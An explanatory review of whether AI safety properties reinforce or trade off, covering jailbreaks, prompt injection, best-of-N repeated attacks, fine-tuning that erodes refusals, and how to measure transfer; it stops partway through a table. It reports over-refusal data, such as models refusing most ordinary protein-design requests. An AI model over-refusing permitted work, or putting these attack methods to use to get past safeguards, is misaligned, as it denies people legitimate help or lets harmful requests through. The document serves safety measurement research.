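# Do AI Safety Properties Reinforce or Undermine Each Other? Instruction Following, Jailbreak Resistance and Refusal of Hazardous Content

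## The properties in question and how training could link them

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train chat assistants in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model to answer questions, follow instructions, and refuse a small class of requests that could lead to serious harm.

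All of these adjustments change the same parameters, so training a model only to keep answers to a requested length may also change how it responds to a question about a pathogen. Nobody can tell from the aim of the training alone whether that change will be an improvement.

### One PIN, several properties

A secret-number example in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) shows how the properties differ. A chat model receives a system message from the company that runs it, a developer message from a business building an application on it, a user message from the person using it, and text returned by tools such as web search. Suppose the system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234, and the user asks for the PIN.

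Instruction following means doing what a prompt asks, including meeting its format and constraints, such as a demand for one-line answers. If the system message forbids revealing 1234 and the user asks for it, no reply can satisfy both. The instruction hierarchy resolves such conflicts by ranking system instructions first, then developer instructions, user instructions and text that tools return. Guo and colleagues define it as a procedure that starts with all possible replies and goes down the ranks. At each rank, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy that rank's instructions, unless none would remain, in which case it ignores those instructions. In this example, the system message rules out every reply that reveals 1234, so the user's request for it is ignored. A user request that doesn't conflict with the system message, such as one for a poem about locksmiths, would still apply.

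Refusal means declining a request, in whole or in part, because answering would be harmful. A model that explains what PINs are for but withholds the number has refused in part. In this example, the model withholds the PIN because the prompt contains a rule against revealing it, but developers want a model to withhold hazardous content (information that would materially help someone make or use a biological or chemical weapon) even when the prompt contains no such rule.

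The user might ask again but disguise the request, for example by claiming to need the PIN for a character in a story. This is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer the model would refuse to give if asked plainly. Jailbreak resistance is how often the model still withholds harmful help when the user disguises the request or keeps pressing. Conversely, the attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful answer. If 4 of 40 disguised requests get the model to reveal the PIN, the rate is 10%.

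Prompt injection attacks come from content the model processes rather than from the user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page in which someone has hidden an instruction to print the PIN. The user has done nothing wrong and may well be the victim.

Finally, suppose the system message gives the PIN and adds that it is not confidential. A model that still declines to reveal it is over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a 2023 case in which a chat model declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, a routine way to stop a program.

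A model that never printed a digit would score perfectly on every test of secrecy here but would be useless for ordinary questions about numbers. A single safety score would hide that uselessness. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) object to single scores on related grounds in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They add that jailbreak success depends on what the tester assumes about the attacker, how many attempts the attacker gets, who or what grades the answers, and which defences are running.

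### How post-training changes behaviour

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations with good replies and adjust the model so that it gives each successive word of those replies a higher probability. To protect the PIN, they would train the model on many conversations in which the assistant declines to reveal it. Lambert describes this as the stage that teaches the question-and-answer format and provides the foundation for instruction following. The model learns by imitation. It doesn't write its own replies during this stage, and the training includes no bad replies labeled as bad, so the model may learn a surface pattern (the word "PIN", then an apology) instead of the intended rule.

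Preference training works on whole replies. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, for example choosing "I can't share that" over "1234". In the classic version, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to turn these judgements into a score, then trains the assistant to give replies that score well. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The score only approximates what people want, and if the developer optimises for it too hard, it keeps rising while the answers get worse. Lambert lists over-refusal among the common signs of this, along with flattery and excessive apology.

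In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. When the grader is a reward model, this overlaps with preference training. In newer work the grader is often a short program that checks an objective fact, such as whether the string 1234 appears in the reply. Such a grader is hard to fool, but the model can still find a shortcut. Guo and colleagues warn that the model could learn to refuse whenever a password comes up, which gets the full score unless some of the training tasks penalise it.

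The training method may affect how much training damages other behaviour. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues, who trained models to navigate city streets using compass directions and then tested them with "left" and "right". Accuracy per step on the altered task was 80.8% before this training, and it rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

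Lambert's explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log P − log Q over samples drawn from P, so the order matters. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence with the training data as P. The samples come from a fixed set of texts, some of which the model would hardly ever have written, so the model has to change its probabilities a lot to fit them. Reinforcement learning uses the model itself as P. It samples replies the model already gives fairly often and reweights them, which changes the model less. In a related study by Shenfeld and colleagues, the drift from the original model on the new task predicted how much it forgot of older ones, with an R² of 0.96. None of these tasks involved refusals, so the results give a reason to expect reinforcement learning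 to have fewer side effects on safety properties, but no direct evidence that it does.

### Why the properties might compete

Early releases of ChatGPT attracted a great many jailbreaks, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered two hypotheses about why they worked.

One explanation for jailbreaks is competing objectives, where a model's capabilities and its safety goals conflict. Training teaches the model both to do what the user asks and to avoid causing harm, and a user can write a prompt that sets one against the other. On this account, better instruction following can make a model easier to jailbreak.

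The other is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training fails to extend to a domain where the model is capable. Pre-training covers far more subjects, languages and styles than safety training does, so the model may answer a harmful request if it comes in a form that the model understands but that safety training did not include. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to guide, that some researchers have found chatbots more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data.

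The two hypotheses make different predictions about training. If objectives compete, more helpfulness training should weaken refusals, and more refusal training should make the model less helpful. Mismatched generalisation doesn't require this trade-off. Refusal training on plain requests would leave the model's responses to disguised requests unchanged, and the gap between the two would widen as the model became able to understand more kinds of disguise. More varied training data could in principle fix this, since the problem is that refusal training on plain requests doesn't generalise to disguised ones.

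Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used both hypotheses to design new attacks on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are now long out of date. The attacks succeeded on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests from the developers' own test sets. Bengio and colleagues write that many current models resist most of the jailbreak methods they describe, though attackers keep finding new ones. The success of Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's attacks also does not show that either hypothesis is the right explanation, since an attack can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it.

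*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which further training made models less safe, even when the new data was benign, and others in which safety training made models less helpful, an effect researchers call the "safety tax". In its own experiment on agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools, however, the gains from safety training persisted through later training for helpfulness.

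There is also a dispute about how much of the conflict comes from training. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method for the Linux refusal, arguing that the developers' data guidelines determined the balance between safety and other abilities, and that deployment settings such as the system message also contributed. If so, the over-refusals of 2023 are evidence about what developers chose to put in their data, but weak evidence for an unavoidable conflict. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats the conflict as something that training can be designed to avoid. Its method trains one model on both harmful and harmless prompts, and for harmful prompts it rewards opposite behaviors in different parts of the same response.

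### Why they might reinforce each other

The simplest reason to expect safety properties to reinforce each other is that several may depend on the same judgement of harm. A model that can identify what an answer would enable someone to do can recognise both that a request hidden in a story is dangerous and that killing a Linux process is harmless. Training that improved this judgement would increase jailbreak resistance and reduce over-refusal, whereas training that only made the model more cautious would increase both. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by checking whether over-refusal falls or rises.

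Another possible link is a habit of obeying higher-ranked rules. Some developers place a written content policy, called a safety specification, in the system message. A harmful request from the user then conflicts with that policy just as the request for the PIN conflicts with the rule about the PIN, and a model that has learned to rank instructions in one case might do so in the other. Guo and colleagues propose this as the reason training on the hierarchy could improve safety. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public statement of intended behaviour, describes a policy based on the same idea. Users and developers can override defaults such as tone, so a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one, but they cannot override hard rules, such as those against helping with a bomb. The habit can help only when a higher-ranked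 rule covers the request.

The broadest possible link is a general disposition to behave well, which training on one kind of good conduct would strengthen everywhere. OpenAI expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broad dispositions, such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding bad surprises. But it is cautious about getting them from any single kind of training, because instruction following, safety boundaries and personality often need different techniques and fail in different ways. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong in a new situation.

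### Three questions that people run together

"Do these properties trade off?" can mean at least three things, and evidence on one of them may have no bearing on another.

Whether safety properties reinforce or undermine each other can be a question about transfer, meaning whether training aimed at one property changes another. Transfer may be positive or negative. To test for it, a researcher has to train a model and compare it with one that did not receive that training.

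The question can also be about correlation, that is, whether models that do well on one property also do well on the other. Statistical studies of many models address this. A company with a large safety team may work hard on refusals and, separately, on jailbreaks, and its models will then be strong on both even if neither effort affected the other. Uneven effort can also hide a real link. A single property may not be uniform within one system, either. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests safeguards against widely accessible jailbreaks, found that robustness varied substantially between providers and between areas of risk.

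The question can also be about a frontier, a limit at which one property improves only if another worsens. Suppose a model estimates how harmful each request is and refuses everything above a cut-off. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, it might refuse 95 harmful and 20 harmless ones with a strict cut-off, or 80 harmful and 5 harmless ones with a looser cut-off. Training that improves the estimates might allow it to refuse 95 harmful requests and only 5 harmless ones, but moving the cut-off would still reduce one kind of error and increase the other. An experiment can therefore find positive transfer while a frontier remains.

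### Why biology and chemistry are the hard case

Help with a biological weapon could contribute to mass casualties, a far greater harm than a leaked PIN. Presumably only a tiny fraction of the people who ask about biology want such help. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several major developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. How much the models add to the danger remains uncertain. Some experts argue that novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

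When the potential harm is this severe, average performance is a poor guide. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) cites Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, 35 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since the same few requests may get through every time. The figure also doesn't show how many legitimate questions the model refused, and a model that refused every biology question would score 100%.

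Legitimate questions are common because much of the science is dual-use, meaning the same answer can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the key weaknesses of national biothreat response strategies, which both a public health official and someone planning to exploit them would need to know. A model can't tell from the wording alone which of the two is asking, and it usually has little other information.

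These requests are also difficult to train on directly. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because a program cannot grade them objectively. Grading an answer about a toxin also takes expertise. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers studying how much AI helps with weapons work often substitute similar but harmless procedures, because the real ones raise legal problems and the results may be dangerous to share. Tasks involving a secret PIN, by contrast, are very easy to train on, and a few lines of code can check the result. Developers therefore have a practical reason to hope for positive transfer from such tasks to hazardous requests.

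## How to measure whether training one property changes another

To find out whether training on one property changes another, a researcher makes two copies of a model. The researcher trains the first copy on property A, such as keeping a PIN secret, and gives the second the same amount of training without the PIN data. The researcher then tests both copies on A and on two other properties, B and C, and subtracts the second copy's scores from the first's.

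The second copy is the compute-matched baseline. The researcher needs it because almost any further training changes a model. If jailbreak resistance rises by five points both after PIN training and after an equal amount of training on mathematics, the rise is not evidence of positive transfer from the PIN data.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used this design at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same compute. One trained entirely on a standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with conversations that reward traits such as honesty and fairness. Any difference in scores must come from the swap or from chance, since even two training runs on identical data would produce slightly different models. The paper's error bars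 cover only variation between test samples. Measuring variation between training runs would require training each model several times, which is expensive.

Many studies lack a baseline model that was given other extra training. Guo and colleagues, for example, compare their trained model's scores with those of GPT-5-Mini, the model they started from, so the differences include the effects of extra training in general.

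### A transfer matrix

With several properties, the results fit in a transfer matrix. Each entry is

T(A, B) = (score on B after training on A) − (baseline's score on B).

The numbers below are invented. Scores are percentages, and higher is better. The last column is the share of harmless requests the model answers.

| | Instruction following | Jailbreak resistance | Refusal of hazardous content | Harmless requests answered |
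|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's score | 80 | 70 | 90 | 92 |
| Change after training on instruction following | +6 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| Change after training on jailbreak resistance | −1 | +12 | +5 | −8 |
| Change after training on refusal of hazardous content | −2 | +3 | +7 | −12 |

The +6, +12 and +7 are the intended effects of each kind of training, and the other entries are transfer effects. The matrix doesn't have to be symmetric. Here instruction-following training lowers jailbreak resistance by four points, while jailbreak-resistance training lowers instruction following by only one.

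Some of these entries may be noise. If each score comes from 100 prompts, the −4 has a standard error of about 6.6 points (treating the two models' results as independent), so it is very weak evidence of a real change. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt usually reduces the noise. A larger matrix is also likely to contain more false positives. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 evaluations from outside their training data, and even if training had no real effect, testing each at the 5% significance level would flag two or three of them. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant. They reported that the trained model beat the baseline on 44 evaluations, 30 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on 3.

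### Keeping the test apart from the training

A gain on B counts as transfer only if the training for A didn't contain something close to the test for B. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping some tasks and attacks out of training. For example, Guo and colleagues tested their model on attacks that people had written in a separate campaign and on attacks from another model trained to produce them. A model that had only memorised the wording of its training attacks would have gained little on either.

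A stricter test leaves a whole subject out of the added training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations from the added 5% and then tested the model on health questions, where it still beat the baseline. This doesn't guarantee complete separation between training and test subjects, because the standard mixture and pre-training also cover health, but both models were trained on those.

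Once a researcher finds transfer, ablations can help show which part of the training data caused it. The researcher removes one part, retrains, and sees which gains disappear. For example, the training set of Guo and colleagues includes tasks that penalise over-refusal, and retraining without those tasks would show how much they help prevent it. Each ablation requires another training run, and removing one part at a time can miss the effect of parts that substitute for each other.

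### Telling better judgement from more caution

None of these safeguards removes the main confound, which is general caution. A model that has only become more cautious also looks safer on every test that contains only harmful requests. In the invented matrix, training the model to refuse hazardous content raised both safety scores, but the model also stopped answering 12% of harmless requests.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures judgement and caution separately. Take again the model that refuses every request whose estimated harm is above a cut-off, or threshold. The estimates for harmless requests form a bell curve, and those for harmful requests form another, equally wide, further up the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

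d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused).

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The threshold's position, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls c the refusal threshold. A lower c means more refusals, averaged over harmful and harmless requests.

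Three invented models show how this works:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56 | 0 |
| More cautious | 97.5% | 30% | 1.96 − (−0.52) = 2.48 | −0.72 |
| Better judge | 97.5% | 10% | 1.96 − (−1.28) = 3.24 | −0.34 |

On a test of harmful requests alone, the cautious model and the better judge both score 97.5%, higher than the original. But only the better judge tells harmful from harmless requests better than the original does. The cautious model's d′ is 0.08 lower than the original's, a gap too small to interpret because d′ has a standard error of about 0.17 with 200 requests of each kind. The better judge's c also falls, even though it refuses no more harmless requests than the original, because c averages over both kinds of request. The two refusal rates are therefore worth reporting alongside d′ and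 c.

Refusals can change a lot while d′ barely changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system messages. As the messages went from vague, to explicit, to explicit with a default for doubtful cases, the average c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, meaning the models refused more. Average d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, with no significant difference. The study changed instructions rather than training, so it doesn't show what training does, but it does show that a developer can raise a model's refusal score with a few sentences in the system message without improving how well the model separates the two kinds of request.

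The method assumes the two bell curves, and Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't test that assumption by sweeping the threshold. The value of d′ also depends on the requests. A test that compares bomb recipes with cake recipes will give a higher d′ than one that compares dangerous virology with ordinary virology, so d′ values from different tests aren't comparable. This matters less in a transfer experiment, because both models answer the same requests.

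*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold* includes a check that doesn't assume normal distributions and would also suit a training experiment. Using one set of requests, a researcher counts those that the baseline answers but the trained model refuses (a) and those that the baseline refuses but the trained model answers (b), then computes log((a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)). If a is 24 and b is 4 on harmless requests, the result is about 1.7, a clear shift towards refusing them. Repeating the calculation on harmful requests shows whether refusals have shifted there too.

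### Scores with no room to move

Current models often refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, which can create a ceiling effect. If the baseline already refuses 100%, the matrix can show a loss on that test but never a gain, so a zero may mean either that nothing transferred or that the score could not go any higher.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task is the same within each set, and only the target changes: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a protein from the most tightly controlled agents and toxins, which the paper labels dual-use. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all refused 100% of the dual-use requests, but refusals of the ordinary requests rose from 32.9% in version 4.5 to 76.6% in 4.7. As a result, Youden's J, the share of dual-use requests refused minus the share of ordinary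 ones refused, fell from 0.671 to 0.234. Because the dual-use score was already at its maximum, any extra caution could only show up as over-refusal. *RefusalBench* tested whole services, including any filters around the model, so training is only one possible cause of the change.

J depends heavily on which requests a tester wants refused. The dual-use requests in *RefusalBench* had a legitimate research purpose, and some biologists would want answers to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a J of 0.132 on these requests, which rose to 0.922 when Weidener and colleagues replaced them with 15 requests that explicitly sought harm.

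The ceiling also affects d′. At a refusal rate of exactly 100%, the formula gives infinity, so Gupta and Tanwisuth add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. With this correction, z is about 2.58 for a model that refuses 100 harmful requests out of 100, and 3.29 for one that refuses 1,000 out of 1,000. Both models refused every request, so the difference of 0.7 comes entirely from the size of the test.

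When models already get the best possible score on a test, a researcher can still look for differences by using harder requests or a finer measure than yes or no. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) studied four small open models that all had an attack success rate of 0% on 100 harmful requests when each model always chose its most likely next word. They then mapped other replies each model could have given by branching into the most probable next words at each step. A grader labelled the end of every branch, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The totals differed by two orders of magnitude between models. Mistral-7B had 0.211 and Qwen2.5-7B had 0.004.

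The opposite problem appeared when Kapoor and colleagues wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreaks. For three of the four models, at least one jailbreak worked on every request, so their success rates were all 100% and again couldn't distinguish them. The probability measure still could, but it requires access to the model's internal probabilities and ignores improbable branches, which may contain the rare failures that matter most for weapons.

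### Attackers who adapt and try again

A fixed list of jailbreaks becomes outdated because developers train against known attacks. It can also bias a transfer experiment. If a tester chose the attacks because they worked on the baseline, a trained model may resist them merely because it differs from the baseline. A fair comparison requires developing new attacks against each model with the same budget.

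Guo and colleagues built such an attacker for their training, using a language model without safeguards that writes a message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, checks whether the attack worked, and revises it until its budget runs out. For testing, they also used people who adapted their attacks as they went. Before the new training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 96% of attempts in a fixed test where users try to get a tutor to reveal the answer to a mathematics problem, but only 63.8% when human attackers could adapt. The tasks differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the fixed test could show an improvement of at most four percentage points.

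Repeated attempts alone can also succeed, as the example of 35 attempts with a 2% chance each showed. The chance of at least one success in K independent attempts, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. In their main test, none of 50 undisguised harmful requests obtained a harmful answer from the older model Llama 2-7B. When they sent each request 100 times, a strict grader counted 50% of the requests as successful.

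Some requests are harder than others, but the formula assumes they are all equally hard. Suppose that 10% of requests have a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt and the rest have none. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 90 attempts only about 10% of the requests will have succeeded, not the 60% the formula predicts. So two models with the same single-attempt success rate can differ sixfold after 90 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to model how the chance of success varies from case to case, and estimates from it how the risk grows with more attempts.

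*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. The paper likens breaking the first condition to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Comparing one model's single-attempt rate with another's best-of-100 rate is the same mistake. In a transfer matrix, every cell of a column must therefore use the same base requests, attacker, number of attempts, sampling settings and grader.

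Measuring rare failures also requires large samples. Small evaluations give wide confidence intervals and unreliable comparisons, a known statistical warning that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to rare failures. In *RefusalBench*, several models refused the explicitly harmful requests in all 75 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for their refusal rate still extended down to 95.1%. The trials repeated 15 requests five times each, so the real uncertainty about new requests is larger.

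### Errors in grading

The choice of how to grade answers as harmful or harmless can affect the results more than the effect under study. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. A grader that only looked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. Of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The graders also had no fixed order of strictness. A third grader, a trained classifier, was more lenient than the language model on the translation attacks, counting 62.7% as successes, but stricter on another attack, where it counted 0% and the language model counted 37.3%.

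Some grading errors only shrink the measured difference between models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared small graders with a much stronger one and found that the weakest rated 44% of severe failures as minor or harmless, against about 10% for the better ones. If a grader misses 44% of harmful answers from both models being compared and makes no other errors, a true 20-point drop in the rate of harmful answers will look like a drop of about 11 points. Errors that depend on the style of an answer do more damage. If training teaches a model to open with an apology and then answer anyway, a grader that treats apologies as refusals will show a safety gain where there was none.

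Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent harmless answers to the same request.

Gautam and colleagues suggest validating a test before relying on it. They ran theirs on ordinary models and on copies with the refusal behaviour removed, and confirmed that the scores separated the two. They also repeated every evaluation ten times. For the ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than many of the transfer effects researchers would hope to detect.

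### Why refusing is a poor stand-in for withholding help

The discussion so far has mostly treated safety as refusing harmful requests. For weapons, safety depends on whether the person asking gets useful help, and a refusal count can overstate or understate how much help they get.

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request and still give no help. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested agents built for scientific work on explicitly harmful requests. The agent DrugAgent refused 8.7% of the time, but graders found harmful answers in 1.3% of cases. Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful can be incomplete or technically wrong. In a transfer experiment, training that makes a model worse at chemistry will therefore lower its attack success rate, so a researcher has to check that the trained model can still do comparable harmless work before calling the lower rate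 a safety improvement.

The reverse error is more dangerous. A model can warn the user and decline part of the request, yet still supply the harmful part. In *RefusalBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of the dual-use requests and partly answered another 64.3%, omitting information and adding caveats. A yes-or-no score counts these partial answers as full compliance, or as refusals if the grader reacts to the caveats. Whether they were harmful depends on what the model left out, which neither label records.

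Better labels make these measurements more accurate. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) first checks whether an answer gives usable help towards the harmful goal. If it does, the answer counts as compliance, even if it also contains a warning or refusal phrase. Otherwise it can count as a refusal, though endless repetition counts as neither. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses three labels (refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance) and reports over-refusal alongside harmful compliance. For harmless requests, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) adds a measure of "useful compliance", so that a model gets no credit for an answer that is polite and willing but wrong.

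*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) criticises the refuse-or-comply score, which gives a model a point for refusing a malicious request or complying with a benign one. For agents, it proposes three separate scores: competence (did the agent do what the user intended?), restraint (did it stay within the authority the user granted?) and resistance (did it avoid obeying an attacker?). An agent that deletes a whole account when asked to delete one folder has complied with a benign request, so the old score gives it the point. The paper also argues that the apparent trade-off between safety and capability is an artefact of the old score, because that score combines competence and resistance in one binary result.

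That last step goes too far, because separate scores can show whether resistance and competence move against each other but can't settle in advance that they don't. Li and Zhao also limit their case to actions, and accept that refusal works where the harm lies in the text itself, as with instructions for making a toxin. The useful part for hazardous content is the advice to report competence and resistance separately.

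Even accurate pass-or-fail labels count all harmful answers equally. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The review proposes multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. After weighting, the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. This weighting alone would be misleading for biological weapons, because such requests are so rare that the result would be close to zero however badly the model behaved. Yu and colleagues therefore propose including severity too, as safety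 engineers do when they multiply the likelihood of an accident by its consequences. For a weapon that could kill many people, the result would then depend almost entirely on the severity figure, which is the part of the calculation with the least justification in existing benchmarks.

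## Helpfulness fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

The simplest test for negative transfer is to take a model that refuses harmful requests, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) on harmless instructions, and count its refusals again. Researchers have done this many times since 2023, and the model usually refuses less afterwards. The drop ranges from one or two percentage points to most of the refusals, depending on the model and the training.

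Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for a single pass through Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Safety weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, perhaps because the original safety data covered them less well.

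Both models are long out of date, but the likely cause still applies. Alpaca examples show the assistant answering, and training on them does not reward refusal. If doing what the user asks and avoiding harm are competing objectives, this training promotes only the first.

### Lost refusals or a damaged model?

A model can also stop refusing because the training has damaged it generally. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a different team from the one behind *IH-Challenge*, measured both effects. They fine-tuned two open models on as few as 100 Alpaca examples, repeated five times, then tested them on plainly harmful requests and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In some runs they adjusted every parameter. In others they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. These are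 the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All parameters, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All parameters, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training on 100 harmless examples raised attack success to 75.4%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 14 points. After 5,000 examples, the score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody would deploy a model that damaged. The last row is better evidence of a loss specific to refusals, because attack success rose by almost 39 points while MMLU fell by about three. Even that result depends on the model, since the same LoRA training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised attack success only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

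Extra safety training gave limited protection against later fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained one version of Llama on 256 additional safety examples and another on 10,000. Both then had an attack success rate of 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rates rose to 85.7% and 59.6%. This 26-point difference in how well the refusals held up could not be seen before fine-tuning, because both rates were already at the minimum.

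Restoring the refusals also took few examples. Ten safety examples returned attack success to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training. Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could still recognise harmful requests but no longer refused them. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in the threshold for refusing than a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Exam questions can't confirm this because they barely test over-refusal, and ten examples of refusing might have made the model refuse harmless requests too.

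*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that when training favours answers over initial refusals on harmless prompts, the effect can spread to harmful ones. This also fits the idea that harmful and harmless requests share a threshold. A developer correcting over-refusal therefore needs to retest the model on harmful requests too.

### Gentler training

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor training settings often cause the loss, rather than an inherent trade-off. These settings include the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters), the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment) and the number of adjustments. Choosing them well cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%. Qi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2023, when higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm.

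With restrained settings, the effect can be hard to see. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on Alpaca and on engineering, legal and cybersecurity questions, stopping each run at the same level of fit. Across three automated attacks, the average success rate rose from 18.8% to between 20.0% and 21.7%, and general ability hardly changed. The scores move in steps of about 1.25 points, which suggests 80 prompts per attack, so the largest rise on any one attack (five points) would be four prompts. When the same team trained on openly harmful data, average success rose to 42.5% with one dataset and 61.7% with another, so the test could detect a large effect.

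In *DataRx* (Qi et al., 2026), a Mistral model with weak initial safety training lost a substantial part of it even at a low learning rate. The higher rate generally produced better accuracy on the new task, so a developer who lowers the rate to protect refusals may give up some of the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to add.

### Does it matter what the safety data looked like?

Most of this work varies the later training, but *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) varied the safety training that came before it. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the team trained its own chat models from Llama 2 base models, which have had only pre-training. The training data mixed 52,000 ordinary conversations with safety examples, which paired harmful prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies.

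For each later task, they picked the safety examples most similar to the task's data, the least similar ones, or a random set. To measure the similarity of two examples, they ran each through a chat model without safety training, took the model's internal state at the last token (word piece) of the answer, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two states. A cosine near 1 means the model represents the two examples in nearly the same way. They then fine-tuned on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries, and tested the resulting model on plainly harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of the 7B model's answers that were harmful.

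| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
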